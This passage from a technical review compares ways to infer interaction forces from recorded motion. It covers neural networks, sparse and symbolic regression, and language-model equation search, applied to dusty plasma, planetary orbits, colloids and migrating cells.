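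SINDy also had two advantages in the simulation that it would lack in an experiment. By measuring distance in screening lengths, the physicists built the correct screening length into every term of the library. In Emory's data that length is unknown, and the fitted value varies almost threefold between pairs. The physicists also chose the threshold by comparing the resulting equations with the true one, which they could do only because they already knew it.

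They suggest trying SINDy next on two particles in a more realistic simulation that includes the ions, and then on experiments with a few particles. For larger groups, they propose inferring an average equation of motion with separate terms for pair forces, the environment and random kicks. Other theorists' mathematical description of non-reciprocal forces in dusty plasmas might supply suitable terms. None of these proposals has been carried out, so nobody has yet shown that SINDy can extract the forces that Emory's network inferred.

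### Learning the forces first

When many particles interact, each particle's acceleration combines the effects of all the others, so a direct search for the force between two particles has to separate those effects. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues made this easier by first training a neural network and then searching for formulas that describe its parts.

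They used a graph network, in which one small network takes the properties of two particles and produces a few numbers, called a message. The program adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network turns the total into an acceleration. Emory's model has a similar structure, but the physicists fixed the second step in advance as Newton's second law.

Splitting the problem makes the search far smaller. If each of the two functions could be any of a billion formulas, a direct search would have to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. After training, we can search for each function separately, which leaves two billion candidates.

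Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on simulations of four or eight particles with known forces, including springs, electric charges and gravity-like attraction. The search recovered many but not all of the force laws. Success depended heavily on how many numbers a message could contain. With 100 numbers and a two-dimensional force that fell with the square of the distance, the true force accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in the main parts of the message. When they limited the message to two numbers, the share rose to 99.3%. A network's internal quantities are therefore not necessarily forces, even if its structure suggests that they are. Emory's pair network produces only one number, which sets the reduced force between two spheres in the equation of motion.

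#### Extrapolating with a formula

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter to look for a formula that gives the density around a clump from the clumps near it. Their new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that people had designed.

They then removed the densest fifth of the clumps, retrained the network and extracted a formula from it. The formula had the same form as before. The table shows how well the network and the formula did on the remaining clumps and on the removed ones.

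| | Average error on the training clumps | Average error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less well than the network did, but its error hardly grew outside that data, while the network's more than doubled. This is one case, in simulated data, but it shows why someone with an accurate network might still want a formula.

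#### Recovering Newton's law of gravity

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to the solar system. The researchers used 30 years of positions from NASA's Horizons service for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network had to infer the bodies' masses along with the force. Like Emory's physicists, the researchers had to fix one mass to set the scale, and they chose the Sun's.

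PySR then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the network's forces. The formula that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to both masses and to the inverse square of the distance. The network's estimates of the masses had been wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network had.

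The researchers emphasize how much they assumed. They built in Newton's second and third laws and gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale, which makes a power law easier to learn. Their data were also very clean, because Horizons supplies positions calculated using the theory of gravity.

Lemos and colleagues built Newton's third law into their model. It calculated one force for each pair of bodies, applied it to one and applied the exact opposite to the other. That assumption would be wrong for Emory's plasma, because a model with this rule could not represent a sphere that attracts its neighbour while the neighbour repels it.

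For the planets, replacing the network's force with a formula corrected the network's errors because the formula was right. A formula that leaves something out can add new errors. For example, the screened Coulomb formula gave a screening length that was much too short for Emory's simulated plasma.

#### Recent versions

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) turned this approach into a general tool for extracting formulas from neural networks. They recovered all four force laws they tested from graph networks trained on simulated particles, but the formula search failed when they ran it directly on the same raw data. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) similarly combines a graph network with PySR, and the search has to describe only the interaction between two points.

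*Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond the pairwise forces that Emory's model assumes. The physicists simulated three atoms with a force that depends on the shape of the triangle they form. It pushes the atoms apart when the triangle is nearly equilateral and pulls them together when they are almost in a line. The physicists trained a network on the accelerations, then ran a formula search on the result. The search returned the exact formula, including its constant.

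They gave the network the cosines of the triangle's angles as well as the three distances. The distances already determine the cosines, but the formula is more than twice as long without the cosines, so supplying them makes it much easier to find.

The recovery also depended on the strength of the three-body force. When Kalabalık and colleagues added an ordinary pair force and set the three-body force to its strength in a real noble gas, the network failed to recover the three-body force because it was smaller than the error in the pair force. The network succeeded when they gave it the exact pair force. A weak three-body force could be just as hard to detect in Emory's data, where the pair force itself is often a small part of the total.

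### Equation search with language models

Language models can now take over some of the choices that people used to make in these searches. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of dividing the work. In one, the language model wrote the equations and a computer fitted only the constants. In another, PySR found the equations and the language model decided which to keep. In a third, the language model chose the variables, the allowed operations and the maximum complexity, then PySR ran the search and fixed numerical tests determined which equations were kept.

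The third arrangement had the best overall balance of accuracy, simplicity, stability and cost on 74 textbook physics equations and seven harder problems. On the textbook equations, it was only slightly more accurate than letting the language model judge PySR's formulas. Language models that wrote the equations themselves did well on familiar forms but failed on unusual ones, such as a complicated equation for bacterial growth.

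Xie and colleagues also used their system on real measurements of lithium-ion batteries. It found a formula that predicts a battery's lifetime from how far its discharge curve shifts between the 10th and 100th cycles. Each additional 0.01 ampere-hours of shift shortens the predicted life by 28% up to a shift of about 0.04 ampere-hours, and by 11% beyond that. On 40 batteries that the search hadn't used, the formula explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of lifetime. The formula is a useful empirical rule, but it doesn't describe the chemistry that causes batteries to fail.

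Textbook equations are a weak test for language models, which may remember them. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) makes this objection and instead uses LLM-SRBench, a set of problems designed to be hard to solve from memory. The methods it compares recovered the exact equation in fewer than 10% of cases.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen language models on 118 problems from current research. One version of the test added new terms to a published formula and hid the result in a simulator. The models had to choose which measurements to make and then work out the equation.

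GPT-6 did best, recovering the complete hidden equation in 42% of the problems. The average across all fourteen models was about 12%. Familiarity with a formula helped the models find the published part of an equation. They found it in 92% of the problems whose formula every model could recite and 61% of those whose formula none could. But familiarity made almost no difference to how often they found the complete equation. The best models are improving quickly, however. GPT-6 scored 72 out of 100 for finding the right structure, compared with 58 for GPT-5.5.

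In the other version of the test, the models looked for formulas in existing scientific data. Huang and colleagues scored each formula on how well it fitted held-back data and on whether it obeyed known scientific constraints. When they compared two models on the same problem, the better-fitting formula was also the more valid one only 53.6% of the time (counting ties in validity as half), barely better than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. These results support the warning from the dusty plasma simulation and cover a much wider range of equations and errors.

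The models also had trouble choosing among their own formulas. Weaker models often came up with formulas about as accurate as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that it is better to select formulas using numerical tests, although those tests can't guarantee that a formula is physically right either.

### Choosing between a formula and a network

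A formula is easy to publish, compare with theory and use in further calculations. If it is right, it also applies at distances where nobody has measured the force. Emory's network can infer the pair force only up to 1.2 millimetres, and its training does not constrain its output beyond that.

A formula that is only approximately right can also extrapolate badly. In the example of the two spheres with wakes, the screened Coulomb formula gives only about half the true force at 2.4 millimetres, twice the largest distance used in the fit.

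A search can only find a formula that its operations or terms can express. Even with point-like wakes, the force between two spheres at the same height contains √(ρ² + h²), where h is the depth of the wake. An evolutionary search would need square roots and exponentials among its operations. SINDy would need separate terms for each possible combination of wake depth and screening length. Real wakes may have a more complicated shape that neither these operations nor these terms cover.

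The Emory physicists didn't have to anticipate any of this, because their pair network can approximate any smooth function of its five inputs. The disadvantage is that the network doesn't produce an equation. To learn how the force changes with height, for example, researchers have to run it at many heights and plot the results.

One could try to get both by running a formula search on Emory's pair network, which already separates the pair force from the other forces. But two of the network's five inputs are the spheres' mean heights, which serve as labels and have meaning only within one run. A formula containing them would not apply to another experiment, so one would first have to replace them with the inferred masses.

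The accuracy of the inferred force would also limit the search. In Emory's simulated test, the inferred force was within 10% of the true force. Howe and colleagues found two weak-form equations, one with a false term and one without, that differ by no more than about 8% at distances between 0.5 and 2 screening lengths. A search on forces with errors of up to 10% could not reliably identify the correct one.

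## Predicting without a force law: black-box models

Suppose one of Emory's spheres bobs steadily 25 times a second while the camera records its height 200 times a second. If heights are measured from the sphere's average height, one can forecast the next by multiplying the present height by 1.414 and subtracting the previous one. If the last two heights were 0.100 and 0.071 millimetres, the next will be 0 and the one after that −0.071. Anyone could find 1.414 by fitting this formula to the recording, without knowing the sphere's mass, its charge or the electric field.

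The same rule forecasts a planet in a circular orbit if an astronomer records its position eight times per orbit and applies the rule to each of its two coordinates, measured from the star. If we read the rule as a force law, it implies a pull toward the centre that grows in proportion to distance. That is about right for the sphere, because its electrical trap acts like a spring over small distances, but wrong for the planet, because gravity weakens with distance. The forecasts are equally good for both, so we can't use their accuracy to identify the force.

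Black-box models do something similar for much more complicated motion. They typically take a stretch of past positions and predict the next one, and training adjusts their internal numbers only to improve that prediction. A model may calculate something equivalent to a force, but training doesn't require it to.

### When a forecast is enough

Emory's model can't forecast the spheres' motion by itself, because it has no equation for their heights. A black-box model trained on all three coordinates could forecast the heights too, and its designers wouldn't have to decide beforehand which forces exist.

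A control system often needs only a forecast of how a machine will respond over the next fraction of a second, because new measurements correct its errors before they grow. A black box can also help when nobody can measure an important variable. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) deals with mechanical systems whose friction depends on a hidden internal state. The controller uses a window of past motion, which the hidden state has influenced. Emory's networks can't do this because they use only the present state.

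Speed is another reason to use a black box. *Machine Learning as a Transformative Tool for (Exo-)Planetary Science* (2026) describes a substitute for the Bern model, a simulation of planet formation that has to calculate the gravity between all the growing planets. Alibert, Davoult and Marques trained a network on about 25,000 simulated systems, each with 20 forming planets, and it can reproduce some of the simulation's results much faster. Physicists already know the forces here, so they lose little if the network leaves them out.

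A black-box forecast can also lead physicists to something they have overlooked. In *Machine Learning Predicts Laboratory Earthquakes*, Rouet-Leduc, Hulbert and colleagues (2017) used recordings from an artificial fault, in which blocks slide past each other over a layer of grains and occasionally slip suddenly. They trained an ensemble of decision trees to forecast the time until the next slip from short stretches of the fault's sound. The model had no friction equation and no record of earlier slips, but it forecast well throughout the slip cycle.

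When the researchers checked which features of the sound mattered, they found that the model relied on a faint signal that people had taken for noise. The model didn't explain the signal, but this finding gave them a reason to look for an explanation. They inferred that the signal came from grains moving continuously as the blocks shifted.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Kepler found geometric patterns that forecast the planets' positions, and Newton later explained those patterns with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, also learns the force when it is trained only to forecast orbits.

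They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and left out the weak forces between planets. The transformer received the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week in half of the systems and six months in the other half. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, about 33,000 times as many as Emory's three networks together. Like a language model, it chose each output from a fixed list. The researchers made the list by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each 0.014 astronomical units wide. (One astronomical unit, or AU, is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun.)

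The transformer forecast positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a rule that repeats the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

#### The test for Newtonian force

To test whether the transformer had learned about forces, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They used the orbits of the solar system's eight planets and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. If the transformer had been using forces to make its forecasts, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predictions for the remaining points were poor, often far from the true direction and strength. A very simple comparison model did well on the same task. It received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and based each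 answer on the two most similar examples.

The researchers next trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used PySR to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and repeated the search on five random samples. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula recovered from the transformer's forces |
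|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on the comparison model's answers, they got Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But PySR returns its best formula even when there is no simple pattern, so a more cautious reading is that the forces the transformer predicts follow no simple law.

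They also ran a more general test with 100 small made-up tasks. In each, the right answer was a simple function of a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and velocities that determine its future motion. After further training on each task, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

#### Was the test fair?

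The comparison model had an advantage because it was given the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from the motion. A planet's orbit around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out the strength of the force from the orbit alone.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in several ways. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass. In the test of force strength, they supplied the true force at two points on each test orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. That transformer also failed, and PySR returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

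The bins are a more serious problem. Inferring Earth's acceleration from three successive weekly positions requires detecting a departure from straight-line motion of about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. For Jupiter the departure is 27 times smaller. Rounding therefore hides most of the information about force in any few weekly positions, so the transformer could predict better by using a long history instead.

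The study leaves open whether AI can learn the law. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* said in its headline that AI models were not ready to make scientific discoveries. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa described the narrower question of whether models had made the leap from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they could.

### Changing what the transformer can use

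In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and got a transformer to represent the right force. They began with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. At the start of training, each of its coordinate bins is an unrelated symbol, so the network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the network's internal codes for the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. An inverse-square force is hard to calculate from coordinates this distorted.

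They then trained new transformers on an easier problem, with one planet and a fixed star of the same mass in every simulation. They made three changes:

- They supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.
- They added random errors to the positions during training. Without these, small forecasting errors built up until the planet fell into the star or flew away.
- They limited how many past positions the transformer could use.

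The last change determined which kind of physics the network learned. For example, suppose a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration toward the star equal to 1, and its position is recorded every 0.2 time units. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves that point toward the star by 1 × 0.2² = 0.040, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. With only two positions, calculating this correction is the most direct way to forecast the next one. With a hundred, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

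To see which method the transformers used, Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal numbers could reproduce the force or the shape of the ellipse. This test is called a linear probe.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer with the longer history also made better forecasts, because fitting many points averages out errors. So the shorter history that led to Newton's force made the forecasts worse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. They also acknowledge that a probe can only detect what researchers already know to look for, and that their transformer doesn't produce an equation.

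#### Why a probe can mislead

Recovering a physical quantity accurately from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) studied DreamerV3, a network that learns to forecast video, using videos of a swinging pendulum. Bao recovered a quantity from three trained networks that correlated with the pendulum's energy at 0.967 to 0.975, but six untrained networks gave correlations from 0.17 to 0.908. Even an untrained network can preserve enough information about position and speed to reconstruct the energy.

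Changing the quantity inside the network is a stronger test. The energy-like quantity should stay constant, but it drifted when the trained networks made long forecasts. When Bao pushed it back toward its starting value at every step, the forecasting error fell by about 3% in all three networks. Doing the same with randomly chosen quantities usually made the forecasts worse, although in one network a few of them helped more. This is modest evidence that the networks used something like energy, and the problem was much simpler than a dusty plasma. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) also reports that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduced physical laws to varying degrees.

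Liu and colleagues' comparison of two and a hundred positions partly protects against this problem, since both scores come from trained transformers and differ in the expected direction. Intervening on the force inside the two-position network would be more convincing.

#### Adding a conserved quantity

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long history and added physics in other ways. In one version, they also trained the transformer to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the mean squared position error over 128-step forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², averaged over three training runs.

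The ordinary transformer's error varied widely between runs, so the researchers extended the comparison to five runs. Its average error was then 0.86, compared with 0.14 for the angular-momentum version. As a control, they trained a version to output a quantity that isn't conserved, and its average error was 2.02. But the control had a lower error than the angular-momentum version in two of the five runs, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from conservation.

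Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, with 25 true forces for each orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary transformer averaged 0.34. The best version used positions relative to the star and an extra training goal that linked its internal state to the planet's movement from one moment to the next. It averaged 0.54, equivalent to an angle of 57 degrees. That is still far from perfect, even though direction should be the easy part, since gravity always points straight at the star. A different version made the best forecasts under ordinary conditions, with an error of 0.06 AU².

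These experiments support Emory's decision to build an equation of motion into the model. They also show that the failure Vafa and colleagues found depends on the transformer's design, since Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent force accurately without giving it Newton's laws. But they had to choose the two-position limit, and they knew from Newtonian mechanics that two positions would be enough.

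### Is the Emory network a black box?

Burton told Emory News that the method is "not a black box: we understand how and why it works". Howe and colleagues partly disagree because they think the network lacks the interpretability of sparse regression. The disagreement is partly about what "interpretable" means, since it can refer to a readable structure, a readable formula or a physical explanation. A model can have one of these without the others.

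A model has a readable structure if its parts correspond to physical quantities. Emory's model does, because it calculates the pair force, the environmental force and the drag separately. Yu and colleagues could therefore plot the environmental force on one sphere as a map of arrows across the chamber. They also plotted the force between two small spheres against height, and interpreted the height where the force begins to rise steeply as the edge of the plasma sheath. Vafa's transformer has no part that one could plot like this, so the researchers had to train it further to output a force.

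Readable structure also makes errors easier to find. Yu and colleagues could compare the particle masses inferred from drag with those inferred from the pair forces only because the model keeps the two separate. They needed that check because the structure alone doesn't guarantee that each part contains the right force.

Emory's network doesn't provide a readable formula. The pair force depends on 2,337 adjustable numbers, none of which has a physical meaning by itself. One can rearrange the 32 units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing the force. The screened Coulomb formula came from the physicists, not the network. Howe and colleagues are right that sparse regression has an advantage here, because it produces an equation whose terms anyone can inspect, but they have tried it only on two simulated particles.

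A physical explanation would derive the form of the force from the behaviour of the electrons, ions and gas. Neither method does this. The network can show that charge grows faster than diameter, but Yu and colleagues still don't know why. If SINDy selected the term e⁻ʳ/r from a list, we would know that it fits the data, but we would understand what it means only because theorists had already derived it from the way a plasma screens a charge.

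Even a formula derived from theory may work in only some conditions. Howe and colleagues describe one that adds the effect of ion wakes to the screened Coulomb potential. It worked well for predicting the dust structures in one experiment on the International Space Station, but was less successful for that experiment's successor, Plasmakristall-4.

Burton's statement therefore fairly describes the model's structure. The physicists know what each network represents, which inputs it uses and how its output enters the equation of motion. "How and why it works" is too strong if it refers to the pair force, because nobody can read that force from the weights or derive it from the physics of the plasma.

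## Applying the method to other many-body systems

Burton told Emory News that the method's framework is "universal" and could "potentially be applied" to other many-body systems. In the PNAS paper, Yu and colleagues call the approach widely applicable to physical and biological systems, including those with "arbitrarily complex interactions". The targets named in Yu's thesis are colloids (small particles suspended in a liquid, as in paint), cells and flocking animals.

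The trained networks apply only to the dusty plasma run they were fitted to, because they identify each sphere by its mean height in that run. The procedure might carry over to other many-body systems. It consists of writing down the known parts of the equation of motion, putting a small network in place of each unknown function, and fitting all the networks to the recorded motion.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of the Emory model to colloids, cells or animals. But physicists have used related methods on colloids and cells, and their studies show how much of the model would have to change.

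### What a new system must supply

| Requirement | How the Emory experiment met it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals that a camera can follow | No more than 18 bright spheres, with 200 positions a second for each | Swapped identities attach one individual's motion to another's label |
| Motion through many arrangements | Swirling ions kept the spheres circulating | The inferred force is unreliable wherever the individuals never went |
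| A measurable stand-in for each individual's properties | Mean height ranks the spheres by size | The fit gives an average force that may be wrong for everyone |
| Forces that act mostly between pairs | Theory predicts this for dusty plasma, to a first approximation | The inferred pair force changes with crowding |
| Influences that depend on different quantities | Position for the environment, distance for pairs, velocity for drag | The fit can divide the total force in many ways |

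A large dataset doesn't guarantee varied motion. In *Learning general pair interactions between self-propelled particles*, Hem, Poncet and colleagues (2025) studied particles that moved as a flock. Neighbours usually pointed the same way and were almost never back to back, so the recordings contained little information about how back-to-back particles interact. The physicists counted how often each arrangement occurred and shaded the parts of their graphs based on fewer than ten cases. A similar count for Emory's spheres would show where the pair network was extrapolating.

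Lemos and colleagues' solar-system network, which the Emory paper cites, inferred a separate mass for each body without needing a measured label. Yu and colleagues therefore overstate the difference from earlier work when they write that they know of no other force-inference technique that can treat particles as individuals. Learning each individual's properties from its motion could help with systems where nothing visible indicates them, but it also adds unknowns to the fit.

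Choosing the inputs takes knowledge of the system. In *Discovering dynamic laws from observations*, Ruiz-Garcia, Barriuso and colleagues (2022) analysed colloids that sometimes stuck to flaws in the surface below them. The researchers left each particle's position in the chamber out of the inputs, because a network that received it would have learned where the flaws were. Emory's physicists had to include position because the force that traps their spheres depends on it.

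### When forces involve more than two particles

In the March 2023 conference abstract *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, Yu, Burton and colleagues expected that their model could be "easily tailored" to other systems with high-quality data. They also reported that it fails in some regimes where the force between two particles depends on many particles at once.

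Suppose two particles repel each other with a force of 10 units when they are alone and 7 when a third is nearby. The pair network receives the same inputs in both cases, so it can return only one value. If the third particle is nearby half the time, a least-squares fit gives 8.5, which is wrong in either case. If a third particle were nearby more often, the fit would give a lower number, so the fitted force isn't a property of the pair alone.

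Such forces are common outside dusty plasma. Shu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, give the example of particles levitated by sound waves. Each particle scatters sound toward the others, producing nonreciprocal forces that involve the whole group. *Dicovering the emergent nonlinear dynamics of acoustically levitated cube clusters* (2026) studies a system of this kind and cites the Emory paper, but the citation doesn't show that the method works there. In a liquid, a moving particle drags fluid with it, and the resulting flow depends on the positions and velocities of several particles.

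One could add another network for groups of three, but this would take more computation because there are many more triples than pairs. Eighteen spheres form 153 pairs and 816 triples, while two thousand form about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion triples.

Even with pairs alone, the training time grows with the square of the number of particles. If training on Emory's 18-sphere recording took three hours, an equally long recording of 2,000 spheres would take about four years on the same computer. But a larger group has far more pairs in each frame, so fewer frames are needed. Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues also shortened the calculation by ignoring pairs beyond a cutoff distance, which they increased until the inferred force fell to zero before reaching it. In their simulations of 2,500 particles, ten frames were enough to learn the forces in a broad range of conditions.

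### Colloids

Emory's spheres take about a second to lose most of their speed to the thin gas. A colloid in water loses its speed almost at once. For the silica spheres that Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues used, 4.28 micrometres wide, this takes about two microseconds, while their camera took about ten images a second. Between images, a steady force therefore produces a steady velocity and no visible acceleration. Physicists call this overdamped motion, and its equation is

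velocity = total force / drag coefficient + random kicks.

In a colloid, the kicks come from collisions with water molecules. Similar kicks were a minor source of error for Emory's moving spheres, but they can dominate the motion of a colloidal particle.

#### Why random kicks require a different fit

Replacing acceleration with velocity in Emory's model would not be enough. For example, a colloidal particle in a weak trap of stiffness k has a velocity of −kx plus random kicks. If the particle is at x₀ in one image and x₁ in the next, we can try to estimate k from how the displacement, x₁ − x₀, depends on position.

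Using the starting position, x₀, gives the right answer if the images are close together in time. Using the midpoint, (x₀ + x₁)/2, gives a stiffness of zero. The displacement multiplied by the midpoint is (x₁² − x₀²)/2, which averages to zero because the kicks push the particle outward as much as the trap pulls it back, so its typical distance from the centre doesn't change.

The weak form used at Emory averages the motion and the forces over the same symmetric time window, so it has the midpoint problem. It would find no trap if applied to this colloid. It works for the dusty plasma because the swirling ions drive most of the motion.

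Using the starting position has a drawback too. If tracking error puts x₀ too far to the right, the next displacement will appear to go too far left, as if a trap were pulling the particle back. Stochastic Force Inference, the method Hem and colleagues used, takes the position at the midpoint, where the tracking errors largely cancel, and adds a correction for the kicks.

#### Results for self-propelled particles

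Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues used a graph network called ActiveNet to study Janus particles, spheres with a metal coating on one half. In an alternating electric field, the two halves respond differently, so the particle propels itself. One part of ActiveNet models the force between two particles, and another models the self-propulsion. Each part has about 90,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 2,337 in Emory's pair network.

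The physicists trained ActiveNet on ten experiments, each with 50–100 images of 1,000 to 6,000 particles. The self-propulsion grew with the square of the electric field, as expected. The particles repelled each other with a force that fell exponentially over about one particle diameter. This repulsion also grew with the square of the field, but its range didn't depend on the field or on how crowded the particles were. They concluded that the main force was probably a screened electrostatic one. When the particles formed clusters, the inferred force departed from this pattern, and the physicists suspected that forces involving several particles had become important.

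In simulations, they also showed how to measure the random kicks. They subtracted the network's predicted velocity from the measured velocity and used the remainder to calculate how fast the particles diffuse. The Emory team treated the remainder only as an error to reduce.

Hem and colleagues analysed similar particles but let the interaction depend on the direction each particle faced as well as on distance. They also allowed for a sideways push and a torque. They found that a particle tends to turn away from its neighbour, most strongly when the neighbour is facing it. This turning was as important as the repulsion, while the sideways push was negligible. ActiveNet could not have found such a torque in the Janus experiments because its pair force depended only on distance, and Emory's pair network has no input for direction either.

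The physicists then put the inferred interactions into a simulation, which reproduced the statistics of the real flock. They also tested whether electrostatic forces alone could explain the interactions. Such forces would satisfy extra symmetry relations that the inferred ones did not, so the flow of the liquid must also contribute. The Emory team drew its conclusion about charge from inferred forces in a similar way.

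#### What Emory's approach could add

Researchers already have several tools for identical colloids. *Inferring interaction potentials from stochastic particle trajectories* (2024) uses a graph network to recover a pair interaction from experimental recordings, and the result agreed with earlier measurements of the same system. *Numerical methods for unraveling inter-particle potentials in colloidal suspensions* (2025) compares several methods, including a version of ActiveNet for particles that don't propel themselves.

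Emory's approach would be most useful for mixtures of particles with different sizes or coatings. But its best check on the forces, comparing masses, wouldn't work because the particles' motion is overdamped, so mass has no visible effect on it. For passive particles with reciprocal forces, researchers could instead compare two estimates of the ratio of two particles' drag coefficients, one from the ratio of their velocities as they repel each other and the other from the strength of each particle's random motion.

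### Migrating cells

Nemenman studies how living cells move, and told Emory News that interactions between cells may help explain why some break away from a tumour and spread. Before the Emory paper appeared, Brückner, Arlt and colleagues had inferred such interactions from experiments (*Learning the dynamics of cell-cell interactions in confined cell migration*, 2020).

The researchers placed cells on a dumbbell-shaped patch with two square islands joined by a narrow bridge. When a cell divided, its two daughters were confined together and collided repeatedly as they crossed the bridge. They photographed the cells every 10 minutes and tracked the nuclei, recording 155 pairs of non-cancerous breast cells over 3,200 hours in total and 90 pairs of cancerous ones over 2,700 hours. The non-cancerous cells usually turned back after a collision, while the cancerous ones usually slid past each other.

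#### How Langevin inference works

A Langevin equation is an equation of motion with a random term. Brückner and colleagues used

dv/dt = F(x, v) + f(|Δx|)Δx + γ(|Δx|)Δv + ση(t).

Here x and v are a cell's position and velocity along the dumbbell, and Δx and Δv are its position and velocity relative to the other cell. F describes how a cell moves on the patch by itself, f describes repulsion or attraction between the cells, and γ describes friction between them. The last term is random noise of strength σ. A cell's velocity persists long enough for acceleration to be a useful quantity, even though a cell doesn't coast like a dust grain.

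The researchers fitted the unknown functions in several steps:

1. Estimate velocities and accelerations from successive positions.
2. Write each unknown function as a weighted sum of simple ones, such as polynomials and exponentials.
3. Find the weights that best reproduce the accelerations, with corrections for noise and measurement errors.
4. Use the remaining scatter to estimate the strength of the noise.

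The corrections matter even with perfect tracking. Suppose we calculate a cell's velocity from two images and its acceleration from the change to the next velocity. A random kick between the first two images shows up only partly in the first velocity, but fully in the second. This makes a fast cell appear to keep accelerating, so an uncorrected fit underestimates the friction. For simple friction and frequent images, the fit gives only two thirds of the true value, and taking images more often doesn't help.

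In the cell experiment, the noise strength was about 50 µm/h^(3/2). Over the 10 minutes between images, the noise changes a cell's velocity by about 20 µm/h.

#### Friction and "anti-friction"

The non-cancerous cells repelled each other and slowed down as they passed, like objects with friction between them. The cancerous cells attracted each other at short range and sped up as they passed. Brückner and colleagues call this speeding up "anti-friction", which is possible because living cells supply their own energy.

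Emory's pair network would have missed this difference because its inputs don't include the particles' relative velocity. One could add relative velocity, but would then have to check that the fit could still separate friction between cells from each cell's own response to velocity.

Brückner and colleagues tested their equation more thoroughly than the Emory group could test its own. They fitted it to changes over short times, then simulated whole trajectories. The simulations reproduced how long cells stayed on opposite islands and how often collisions ended in each kind of behaviour. The Emory group would need an equation for vertical motion to run such a simulation.

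The researchers also tested the interaction they had inferred on the dumbbell in a new environment, a straight track. They filmed single cancerous cells there to learn how the cells moved alone, added the interaction, and correctly predicted how often pairs would slide past each other. Emory's physicists have not tested whether a pair force inferred from one run predicts the motion in another.

Brückner and colleagues say their inferred terms describe accelerations, not mechanical forces between the cells. Much of the "repulsion" occurs because chemical signals reorganize a cell's interior after contact, causing it to turn around. A cell's internal state is also hard to capture in a label because it can change during a collision.

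Larger groups of cells would be a natural next step. The 2023 review *Learning dynamical models of single and collective cell migration* mentions migrating tumour clusters of up to eight cells, slightly smaller than the groups of particles that the Emory team tracked. But cells in a cluster touch several neighbours at once, so their interactions may not be pairwise.

### Animal groups

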